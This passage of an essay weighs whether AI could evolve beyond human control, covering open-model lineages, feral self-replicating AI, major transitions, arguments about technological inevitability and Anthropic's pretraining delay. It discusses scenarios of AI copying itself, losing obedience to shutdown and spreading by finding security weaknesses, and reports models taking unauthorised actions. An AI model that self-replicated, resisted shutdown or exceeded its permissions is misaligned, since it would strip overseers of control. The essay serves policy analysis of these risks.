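Open models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to classify. Boudry sees the people who use them as a crowd of breeders. Müller and colleagues reply that selection acts at several stages of a system's life, so later users can undo what the original company selected for. A company may want docility, but a platform may prefer versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and criminals may prefer versions good at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this and says that criminals are breeders too.

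One test of whether AI models can evolve without human control is whether they would keep producing descendants if people stopped working on them. The Hugging Face data that Cebrian analysed contain about three million recorded links between parent and child models. Each link exists because a person altered a model or set up a program to do so. If all these people stopped, the models would have no more descendants, whereas feral pigs breed without farmers. The "fast and directed" mutations that Laufer and colleagues found also look like the work of people with similar aims. By this test, open models are bred by many people and do not form an ecosystem.

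But control also means being able to end a lineage. A dog breeder who regrets a new breed can stop mating the dogs, but a company that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies. People therefore direct the creation of each new open model, but nobody can end the lineage. Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, and Müller and colleagues are right that it is much harder to govern than dog breeding.

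Breeding could also turn into an ecosystem gradually, without a sudden escape. Suppose one program merged the most popular models every night and published the results, while other programs downloaded whichever models scored best in automatic tests. People would have set up all the programs, but no one would have chosen to make any particular new model. Researchers could watch for this by measuring the share of new models that a person individually decided to make. If that share kept falling, people would be losing control of the population.

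### The exchange of July 2026

In a PNAS commentary, published with a reply by the three authors, Boudry wrote that they had overstated how close we are to a dangerous kind of evolution. He expects some AI systems to reproduce in the wild eventually, by accident or because someone malicious releases them. But he thinks selfish drives would emerge only after a very long period of blind selection, and that present techniques aren't bringing us to the verge of that.

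Müller and colleagues object that breeding for intelligence erodes control, and they also appeal to precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

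Boudry answers that precaution can also harm people. He says that the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, though COVID caused far more clots. He is more open to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower principle, which applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

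This objection works well against planning only for the worst case, but less well against the Rio wording, which asks for cost-effective measures. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents probably meets that standard, and Boudry supports one. Its drafters would have to define it carefully, because the harm comes from copying without permission, and AI agents routinely start extra copies of themselves to share work on computers their owners have paid for.

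The other disagreement is about timing. Müller and colleagues point out that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. They accept that this ability did not evolve but say it makes an ecosystem possible. This partly answers Boudry's argument about generations. Wild organisms had to evolve the ability to reproduce, while an AI system could begin with it and start spreading because of a fault or a criminal's instructions. It still wouldn't have an evolved drive to survive, and making one copy is much easier than sustaining a population that can outlast attempts to remove it.

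They also disagree about a comparison with COVID. The PNAS paper had asked whether we were approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had evolved by natural selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. The authors replied that they had meant that people knew beforehand how such viruses could reach humans and could have made stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all the routes, and expects feral AI to be similarly hard to foresee.

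### When does a system become a lineage?

Regulators can't make much use of the word "ecosystem" without a way to recognise one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed five properties for them to look for. The table applies these properties to four cases.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Open models | Computer viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
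| Makes copies by itself | Yes | Only within the experiment | No, people copy them | Yes |
| Passes on changes | In its code | In its code | In parameters | In their code |
| Source of variation | Random errors | Rewriting by a language model | Mainly fine-tuning and merging | Mostly programmers |
| Source of selection | Competition for memory and time | Problems that people chose | Users and developers | Security software and programmers |
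| Access to the outside world | None | Very limited | Depends on the user | Infected computers |

The programs in Tierra met every condition for evolving without human control except access to the outside world. Computer viruses have that access and meet the other conditions, but they have little ability to vary without a programmer. The danger would be an AI system that met all the conditions.

Some of the properties are more informative than others. Rana and Singh count rewards, test scores and commercial success as sources of selection, so nearly every AI product is under selection, and this property can't distinguish breeding from blind selection. They also cite Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, skills and memory during one long run. This is learning, and it becomes evolution only if the agent has offspring that inherit what it wrote. Independent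 copying and outside access are the properties that would let a changing program spread.

Their suggested rules concentrate on those two. No AI system should acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and developers should be able to revoke any version. Developers of powerful agents would also record the descent of instructions, memories, tools and merged models. These records would help researchers who now rely on what people choose to declare on Hugging Face. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?"

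They call these rules thresholds but don't attach numbers to them. *R* would be a natural number to add. Developers could release an agent into a sealed network with ordinary security software and count how many copies each copy made before the software deleted it. An *R* of 0.01 would be reassuring, but an *R* of 0.9 would be a reason to stop. The population would still die out in the test, but better tools or a less careful network could push *R* above 1.

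### What escaped animals and plants keep

AI systems that escaped human control would start with the traits people had given them, so it matters whether such traits last. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens to domesticated species that escape. The evidence supports Darwin, who doubted the belief of many early naturalists that such species always return to the wild type.

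Some effects of domestication are very persistent. Many domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and most studies have found that feral populations don't regain the lost brain size. The dingo is an exception, but it has lived wild for at least 3,000 years. Behaviour seems to change more readily. Feral roosters are more aggressive than domestic ones and warier of predators, though part of the difference may come from learning rather than evolution.

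Farmers selected rice plants that hold on to their seeds until harvest. A wild plant like that would hardly spread. Weedy rice, which descends largely from cultivated rice, has regained the ability to scatter its seeds. In the United States, it did so through changes in genes other than the main one that domestication had altered. In Southeast Asia, it partly reacquired the old variant of that main gene by crossing with wild rice.

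Other domestic traits help in the wild. A gene for black coats passed from dogs to wolves and spread across a continent, possibly because it improves survival. Gering and colleagues suspect that the genes farmers selected for fast growth and high fertility often help feral populations become established.

The closest counterpart in AI to a crop holding on to its seeds is stopping when told to. Copies that obeyed every order to shut down would leave fewer descendants, so blind selection would probably act against that trait first. Programming skill would last because it would help a feral system spread. A pleasant manner might also last if it persuaded people to keep the system running. A feral AI could therefore lose only the trait that made it safe and remain as charming as the product it descended from.

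Exact copying would slow this down at first, because an escaped model would stay as obedient as before until something changed it. But that change wouldn't have to come from its own mutations. Of 23 plants that turned into weeds or invaders, about half did so after crossing with another variety or a wild relative. Although there are no wild AI systems to cross with, an escaped model could merge with one of the many published models.

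### Does either side have to win?

Boudry thinks that even feral AI would not mean the end of the world. He points to computer viruses, which people have been fighting for decades. A new virus may have an early advantage, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders catch up long before every computer is infected. He expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which obedient AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. Only a system that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win permanently, and he finds that very implausible.

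The Conficker worm fits his description. It appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Years later neither side had won, and the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of machines whose owners had never installed the fix.

When defenders close off one way into a computer, an ordinary virus can't find another. Its programmers have to do that, and they need sleep and may be deterred by the risk of prison. An AI system might find the next weakness itself and share it with every copy. Defenders could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses first, and they would have far more computing power than an escaped AI system. But the repairs would only help if people installed them, and many victims of the Conficker worm had not installed the available fix.

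Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One exception is a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians, which has apparently wiped out about 90 species in the past half-century. It survives because it also lives on species that it doesn't kill. A parasite with only one host species would die out with it. Feral AI would at first depend on humans in the same way, since it would need people to run the power stations and make the chips. That dependence would give humans some protection, but less as machines took over those jobs.

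A parasite can also be terrible without threatening extinction. People and malaria have been evolving together for many thousands of years and neither has wiped out the other, yet malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Boudry's examples are good evidence against a sudden and permanent defeat, but they don't show that we could live comfortably with feral AI.

### A new major transition?

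Szathmáry also warns of a new "major transition" in which AI replaces humans or at least dominates them. He and the biologist John Maynard Smith made the term famous in 1995, using it for events such as the joining of genes into chromosomes, the merger of simple cells into complex ones, and the evolution of animals and plants from single-celled organisms.

According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, the original definition combined two processes. Formerly independent things came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, and new ways of passing on information evolved. Many biologists now count only the first, which they call a transition in individuality. A human body is an individual in this sense because nearly all its cells no longer reproduce independently. Language was on the original list, but people who use it still have their own children. *A reassessment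 of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes the objection that language did not integrate free-living people into a higher-level individual.

AI has a better claim under the broader definition. Müller and colleagues observe that developers now pass on traits through small add-on sets of parameters and recipes for merging models, and that teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. In a Conversation article republished by Open Forum, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies that similar things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition. The teams don't meet the narrower definition. A program usually assembles them for a task and then disbands them. To become individuals, they would have to produce daughter teams, and their members would have to lose the ability to reproduce outside a team.

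Major transitions don't normally involve replacement either. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler forms go on living alongside more complex ones. Bacteria, for example, still thrive. If AI did replace humans, it would look more like a genetic takeover, an idea Moravec borrowed from Cairns-Smith, in which one carrier of heredity displaces another. A lineage of AI systems could be entirely new and very dangerous without being a major transition in the narrow sense.

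### Humans and AI as one individual

Paul Rainey, a microbiologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, has proposed that humans and AI could merge into one evolving individual, which would meet the narrow definition. Two kinds of microbe once merged in a similar way to form the complex cell. One of them became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of our cells with energy and can no longer live alone. The institute's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls Rainey's proposal speculative.

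Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that it would take surprisingly little for AI systems to come to evolve without human control. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. Each child would then inherit an AI as well as genes. If some pairings of person and AI led to more children than others, natural selection could act on the pair. Over time, each partner might become unable to manage without the other. Rainey calls an outside arrangement like this law a scaffold, because it provides the heredity that the partners can't yet provide for themselves.

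He illustrates scaffolding with an experiment on 60 small communities of bacteria. The bacteria were identical except that some glowed red and others green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every two days the researchers discarded half the communities and used samples from the rest to found new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, green cells took over every community within 35 rounds because they grew faster. When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixtures stayed yellow.

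Selection among groups can therefore overcome selection within them. But the researchers chose and copied the groups, so this was another case of breeding. Rainey expects that with continued selection, the bacteria will keep the mixture balanced by themselves and no longer need the scaffold. That prediction comes from mathematical models, and the experiment did not show it.

A more serious difficulty with the plan for people is that outsiders keep changing the software. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and none arrived later. An inherited AI would have to meet a similar condition. Suppose its maker updates it four times a year, and each update preserves 99% of what was distinctive about the family's version. After 25 years and 100 updates, only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain for the next generation.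 Real updates often replace the whole model. A family's AI would then resemble other customers' systems much more than the one the grandparents used, and selection would have little inherited variation among families to act on.

Rainey (2026) widened the idea to three routes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Powerful AI systems might persist without reproducing and change the conditions in which people evolve, though this alone wouldn't create a new individual. AI lineages that already reproduced by themselves might form partnerships with people, or people might make AI part of what children inherit, as in his earlier proposal. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself. Contagious cancer in dogs and Tasmanian devils is the nearest warning from biology, because cells from one animal have become a separate lineage that infects others.

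He also suggests that companies might reach this point before families do. Yudkowsky thought companies could hardly evolve because they rarely have offspring that closely resemble them. But if an AI system stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system into a new company and hire new people to work with it.

These proposals need different kinds of heredity.

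| Possible individual | What has to reproduce | What the offspring have to inherit |
|---|---|---|
| A feral AI lineage | AI systems, without human permission | Parameters, code or memories |
| A person with an AI | Human parents, together with their AI | Genes, and an AI that resembles the parents' own |
| A company with an AI | Companies, by founding new ones | Routines and decision rules stored in the AI |

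A feral AI lineage would have the most reliable heredity because software is easy to copy, but it would struggle to survive. A person paired with an AI has the opposite problem, since humans reproduce without help from engineers but the AI part is hard to pass on unchanged. Even a successful pair might not think as a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question.

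The company is the most plausible of the mergers, because owners would have a reason to copy a profitable system accurately and could do it every year. The people in it might not be in charge. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and are now indispensable to us, but they have lost most of their genes and the cell's nucleus largely controls them. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

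## Does evolution show where technology is heading?

Sutton uses four ages to present events like these as steps in one ascent: cells joined into bodies, apes learned to talk, and people now build machines that write code. Boudry and Friederich reject this kind of thinking as teleological, meaning that it attributes a goal to a natural process. They are right that evolution has no goal, but a process can have a direction without one, as a river does. Whether evolution has a direction is therefore a separate question, and biologists have devised several tests for it.

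### A walk beside a wall

For most of its history, life on Earth consisted of single cells. Now there are also whales and people, which are much more complex. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this increase in maximum complexity could have happened even if evolution had no tendency towards complexity. He compared life to a drunk man staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The man is as likely to stagger one way as the other, but he can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. The wall represents the minimum complexity of life, since nothing much simpler than a bacterium can survive by itself. Life began close to that minimum, so its lineages had room to move only towards greater complexity.

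In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start with a complexity of zero. At each step, a lineage's complexity rises or falls by one with equal probability, except that a lineage at zero stays there instead of falling.

| | Likeliest complexity | Average complexity | Highest of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 steps | 0 | 7.5 | about 34 |
| After 10,000 steps | 0 | 79 | about 340 |

The average grows roughly as √(2*n*/π), where *n* is the number of steps, and the record grows at the same rate. Anyone who followed only the record holder would see steady progress, even though no lineage was more likely to rise than to fall except at the wall.

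Gould pointed out that bacteria are still the most common living things and that many lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their guts. In Ray's Tierra simulation, the parasitic programs were also shorter than the programs they came from.

The biologist Daniel McShea called a trend like Gould's "passive". In a "driven" trend, lineages tend to rise wherever they start. In 1994 he set out three ways to tell the two apart.

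1. Look at the minimum. In a driven trend the simplest forms usually become more complex too, while in a passive trend they stay where they were.
2. Compare ancestors with their descendants, using only lineages far from the wall. In a driven trend, increases outnumber decreases.
3. Take a single branch of the family tree that began far from the wall. In a driven trend its members are likely to be spread lopsidedly, as in the tree as a whole. In a passive trend they should be spread about evenly to either side.

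Checking the minimum is the weakest of these tests, because simple forms might survive for some other reason even when most lineages are becoming more complex. Comparing ancestors with descendants is the most direct test, but it requires good fossils.

Evolution does contain driven trends, but these are trends in particular traits within particular groups. John Alroy found in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9% larger than older species in the same genus, which is a driven trend in size. Crustaceans seem to have evolved more specialised sets of limbs in many separate lineages. But McShea found no overall tendency for the backbones of mammals to become more complex. These results don't support the idea of a general drive towards intelligence, let alone towards machines.

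AI would probably pass McShea's second test easily, since each company's new flagship model is nearly always more capable than the last. But we know this trend exists because developers and their customers want more capable models, and a driven trend lasts only as long as its cause. Airliners became steadily faster from the 1920s to the 1960s, but fuel costs and noise kept most of them below the speed of sound, and the last Concorde retired in 2003. Someone extrapolating from the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted supersonic travel for everybody.

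### Replaying the tape

Gould had argued earlier, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), that if we could rewind the history of life and let it run again, the result would be different every time, because small accidents early on would change everything that followed. Biologists call this contingency. On this view, both people and their machines exist by luck.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris gave the opposite answer in *Life's Solution* (2003). He collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution to a problem. Bats and dolphins both find their prey by echo, and crows and apes both make tools. He concluded that few ways of living work well, that evolution repeatedly arrives at them, and that something like a human being was more or less bound to appear.

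We can't rewind the history of life, but Richard Lenski has done something similar with bacteria. In 1988 he founded twelve populations from almost identical *E. coli* cells and grew them all in the same broth. It contained a little glucose for them to live on and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations, his team froze samples of each population so they could revive them later.

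In some respects the twelve populations evolved in parallel. All of them came to grow faster on glucose, and their cells became larger. But by generation 60,000 only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which took it about 31,000 generations.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then used the frozen samples to replay that population's history. The ability evolved again only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations. If it had needed only one rare mutation, revived cells from any period should have been equally likely to acquire it. Some earlier change, with no obvious connection to citrate, had made the later one possible. The last step duplicated a piece of DNA, which put an existing gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present.

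This is strong evidence for contingency, though a later experiment complicates it. In 2016 a group at the University of Idaho grew *E. coli* on a diet that selected much more strongly for eating citrate, and the ability appeared dozens of times, sometimes in fewer than 100 generations. How contingent an outcome is therefore depends partly on how strongly selection favours the steps towards it.

Problem-solving intelligence has evolved several times, in apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses, which supports Conway Morris's view. Yet only one lineage that we know of has built complicated machines. Australia and New Zealand were isolated for tens of millions of years, and no machine-building species appeared in either before people arrived. Biology therefore offers decent evidence that evolution tends to produce clever animals, but very little that it tends to produce animals that build machines.

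### One hundred and forty-eight inventions

Technology offers better evidence of repetition than biology does, because people often invent the same thing twice. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any particular inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist. They also thought that nobody could know in advance what the next invention would be, which limits the list's use for forecasting.

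The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives many more examples in *Progression of the Inevitable*, including five inventors of the electric telegraph and three of logarithms. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) compares such cases to convergence in biology. He suggests that if we could replay history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

Comparing the telegraph's invention to convergent evolution somewhat overstates how independent the inventors were. The ancestors of crows and apes split more than 300 million years ago, but the inventors of the telegraph lived in the same few decades, read about the same experiments with electricity and used the same kind of battery. They are more like Lenski's twelve flasks of bacteria, which all started from the same strain. Their success shows that the telegraph was likely given the science of the 1830s, but not that the science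 itself had to develop as it did.

A calculation by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price gives another reason for caution. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one and 264 will have two or more. So about 42% of the apples found are "simultaneous discoveries", even though the men miss more than a third of the apples. A long list of inventions made more than once is therefore compatible with many inventions that nobody made.

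If *k* is the average number of attempts per apple, the share that everyone misses is *e*⁻ᵏ. That is 37% for one attempt, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. A discovery becomes nearly certain because people keep trying. The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued similarly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. AI meets both conditions today, but investigators' attention depends on funding and permission, which governments can influence.

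### "Already written"

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest modern use of this evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They write that humanity is less like the captain of a ship than like a stream running down into a valley, where the water will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. Their argument has five steps.

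1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, in a "tech tree" that nobody designed.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, often in several places at once.
3. Societies with no contact develop the same basic technologies.
4. Bans fail when a technology offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
5. Machines that replace workers will beat tools that help them, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

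They conclude that people will automate practically every job, whatever anyone decides now.

Technologies depend on earlier ones, and many famous inventions came soon after their prerequisites. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office about the telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But other inventions came slowly. People had cloth, paper and fire for many centuries before the Montgolfier brothers sent up a hot-air balloon in 1783. Slow cases like this rarely get listed, because nobody records the years when an invention was possible but didn't happen.

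Their evidence on isolated societies is more interesting. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a people who had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and a professional army. This is real convergence, but it was incomplete. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. The Incas governed millions of people without writing and kept their records on knotted cords. A European in 1500 who predicted the Americas from European history would have been right about kings and taxes but wrong about carts and account books.

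Barnett and colleagues also point to the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately and both work like a camera. Their general design is strikingly similar, but vertebrate eyes have a blind spot, a flaw that octopus eyes lack.

They argue that a technology is easier to ban when it has a substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal and gas, but it failed in the 1990s to hold back strong encryption, which had no substitute. They accept that the worldwide halt on human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

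That reply is fair, and it also applies to editing genes that people pass on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and more than 70 countries prohibit the practice. American start-ups nevertheless announced in 2025 that they would work on it. The restraint has been real and useful so far, but people have never had to maintain it while a rival was getting rich or winning wars by ignoring it.

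The reply also narrows the thesis. Barnett and colleagues begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order regardless of our choices. By the end, they defend a claim only about technologies that give quick and overwhelming advantages, and they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate even those. This narrower claim is close to Dafoe's view of military technology and considerably easier to believe than the stream metaphor.

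### Whether, when and in what form

Calling a technology "inevitable" can mean that people will invent it at some point, that they will invent it at a particular time, or that it will take a particular form. The evidence is strongest for the first claim. If a technology is possible and useful, somebody will probably make it eventually, because there is so much time in which to try. But that prediction is safe partly because it has no date, so waiting can never prove it wrong.

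Even if a technology is inevitable, when it arrives can matter enormously to the people alive at the time. The first press to print books in Turkish for Muslim readers opened in Istanbul in the 1720s, nearly three centuries, or ten generations, after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about how much of the delay was due to official hostility. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, think people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

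Form is where accidents have the most influence. The economist W. Brian Arthur used a simple game to show why. A player starts with one red ball and one white ball in an urn, then repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls soon settles down, but it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. Technologies behave like this when each sale makes the next one easier, for instance because more mechanics know how to repair the product. Someone who saw only one run of the game might well think the final share was inevitable.

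The US Navy wanted compact nuclear reactors for its submarines and chose a design cooled with ordinary water. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, engineers had far more experience with this design than with any other, and most of the world's reactors still use it. Nuclear power might have come anyway, but a different first customer could easily have led to a different kind of reactor. Neural networks similarly took off partly because they ran well on graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games.

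### What inventors get paid for

The economist Daron Acemoglu has studied a more deliberate influence on form, which is what inventors expect to earn. In his theory of directed technical change, two forces compete. High prices encourage inventors to save on whatever is scarce, while large markets encourage them to invent things for whatever is plentiful. In the basic model, the ratio of inventions that help one group of workers to inventions that help another settles in proportion to

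(*Z*/*L*)^(σ − 1),

where *Z* and *L* are the sizes of the two groups and σ measures how easily one can do the other's work. If *Z* doubles and σ is 2, the ratio doubles, because the bigger market wins. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 71% of what it was, because scarcity wins.

There is good evidence that inventors respond to markets. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the ages of the American population to predict demand for different drugs, and found that a 1% increase in the size of a drug's potential market led to roughly 4% more new non-generic drugs. Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues later showed, in a model of clean and dirty energy, that a temporary policy can have permanent effects. In the model, once clean technology has caught up, inventors keep improving it without a subsidy because doing so is now more profitable.

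Whether a company buys the robot that cleans rooms or gives its cleaner a better tool depends on relative cost, which governments partly set through taxes. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more in the 2010s, but taxed software and equipment at about 5% after 2017. So some of the "unavoidable economic incentives" in the Mechanize essay come from tax laws that governments can change.

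Barnett and colleagues could answer that taxes matter only when a machine and a worker cost about the same. If a robot did the job for a tenth of a cleaner's wage, no plausible tax would save the cleaner's job. They may be right in the long run, but policy could still determine which jobs machines take first and how much time people have to prepare.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, defends this kind of steering in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize. Drago rejects total determinism and argues for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This can work without anyone stopping a technology forever, as long as the order of invention is flexible. The research on drugs and energy suggests that it is, at least where several lines of work are possible at the same time.

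### Six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay that is a small test of how far one company can change the timetable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the view, opposite to Mechanize's, that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

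Amodei called the delay "very substantial". In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project added the delay to its model of AI progress and got a very different impression. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results. It also gives estimates for a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

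| Measure | Median effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait for every improved model, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later |

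These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Still, 42 days of delay gained roughly two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better methods, and the next model would benefit from whatever they found. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway.

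Rivals limit the effect of one company's restraint still further. Suppose the leader would reach some capability on 1 June and its closest competitor three weeks later. If only the leader is delayed by six weeks, the competitor gets there first, and the capability arrives just three weeks later than it would have. If both are delayed by six weeks and nobody else is close, it arrives six weeks later. Fudan University describes a report that reaches the same conclusion about pauses, and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with checks that they have done so.

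Lifland's estimate of two or three days covers only one company delaying one stage of its work, so it doesn't show that joint restraint would also be futile. But joint restraint wouldn't automatically work. If every company delayed pretraining by six weeks and carried on with its research, the gain might again be small. The 60–90 day rule does better in the model because it slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland thinks even that is far too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so in his view the two countries would have to agree on it.

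Amodei believes that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He puts more faith in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. Such copying is a form of horizontal transmission that favours safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to lead by example, and so makes everyone go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

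Anthropic had already paused some training for several weeks in the autumn after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was the second leading laboratory, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause. Later in September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. None of these steps is a verified agreement to slow down, so nobody yet knows how well one would work.

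A forecast of arrival dates also can't measure part of what Amodei was trying to do. Six weeks spent on security and alignment might change the form of the next model, making it harder to steal and better behaved, even if it arrived at almost the same time.

### Two forecasts

Two forecasts of the very long run also differ on whether people can coordinate. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could gradually remove most of what makes life worth living. He imagined a future population of uploaded minds and AI systems that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on friendship, play, art and other things people value for their own sake, while others spend everything on growth.

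The difference compounds. If the two groups start at the same size and the one that enjoys life grows 1% more slowly each year, its share of the population falls to about 27% after a century and 0.7% after five centuries.

Bostrom knew that natural selection had produced play and humour, so he had to explain why it wouldn't preserve them. He suggested that many such traits may have evolved because they take time and energy, and so show off one's health or talent. Minds that could inspect each other directly wouldn't need such displays. In a bleaker scenario, minds hand over one task after another to specialised programs until no part of the system is conscious. The resulting civilisation could be immensely productive, but there would be nobody in it to benefit.

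He didn't think this was inevitable. His remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top, which could, for instance, tax pure growth and support lives worth living. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or even a set of moral rules with effective enforcement. But an authority strong enough to stop evolution could also do terrible things, and no rival would be left to prevent them.

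Boudry and Friederich expect the opposite trend. They argue that natural selection was the only source of complex design on Earth for billions of years, but human intelligence has been gradually replacing it. In rich countries few children die and most people have small families, which weakens selection. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and people increasingly choose how their animals breed. People have also rewritten laws and standardised languages that used to change with little planning. Since intelligence has reduced the role of blind selection so far, they argue, much greater intelligence should reduce it further. They ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its development to such a clumsy process when it could design its successors.

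They call this tentative, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Mammals account for only about 0.03% of the carbon in living things, and bacteria, insects and weeds still evolve without our direction. Human intelligence has even created new undirected selection, as when farmers spray insecticide and the resistant insects survive and multiply. Small families may not last. The Amish have many children, most of whom stay in the community, and their population has been doubling about every 20 years. If the wish for a large family passes from parents to children, by genes or by upbringing, selection will favour it however well educated everyone else becomes.

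The main difficulty is that foresight lets an agent control only its own choices. Each of Bostrom's growth-obsessed minds might understand exactly where the competition was leading and still be unable to leave it, because a mind that stopped to enjoy itself would lose ground to the others. A single superintelligence could design its successors without competition, as Boudry and Friederich imagine, but a thousand rival ones might not be able to. To replace blind selection permanently, they would need a way to make binding agreements and catch cheats, which greater intelligence might well help them find. The heads of today's AI companies are intelligent too, and several say the race is going too fast, but they haven't yet agreed to slow it down.

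## If machines continue evolution, should people accept being succeeded by them?

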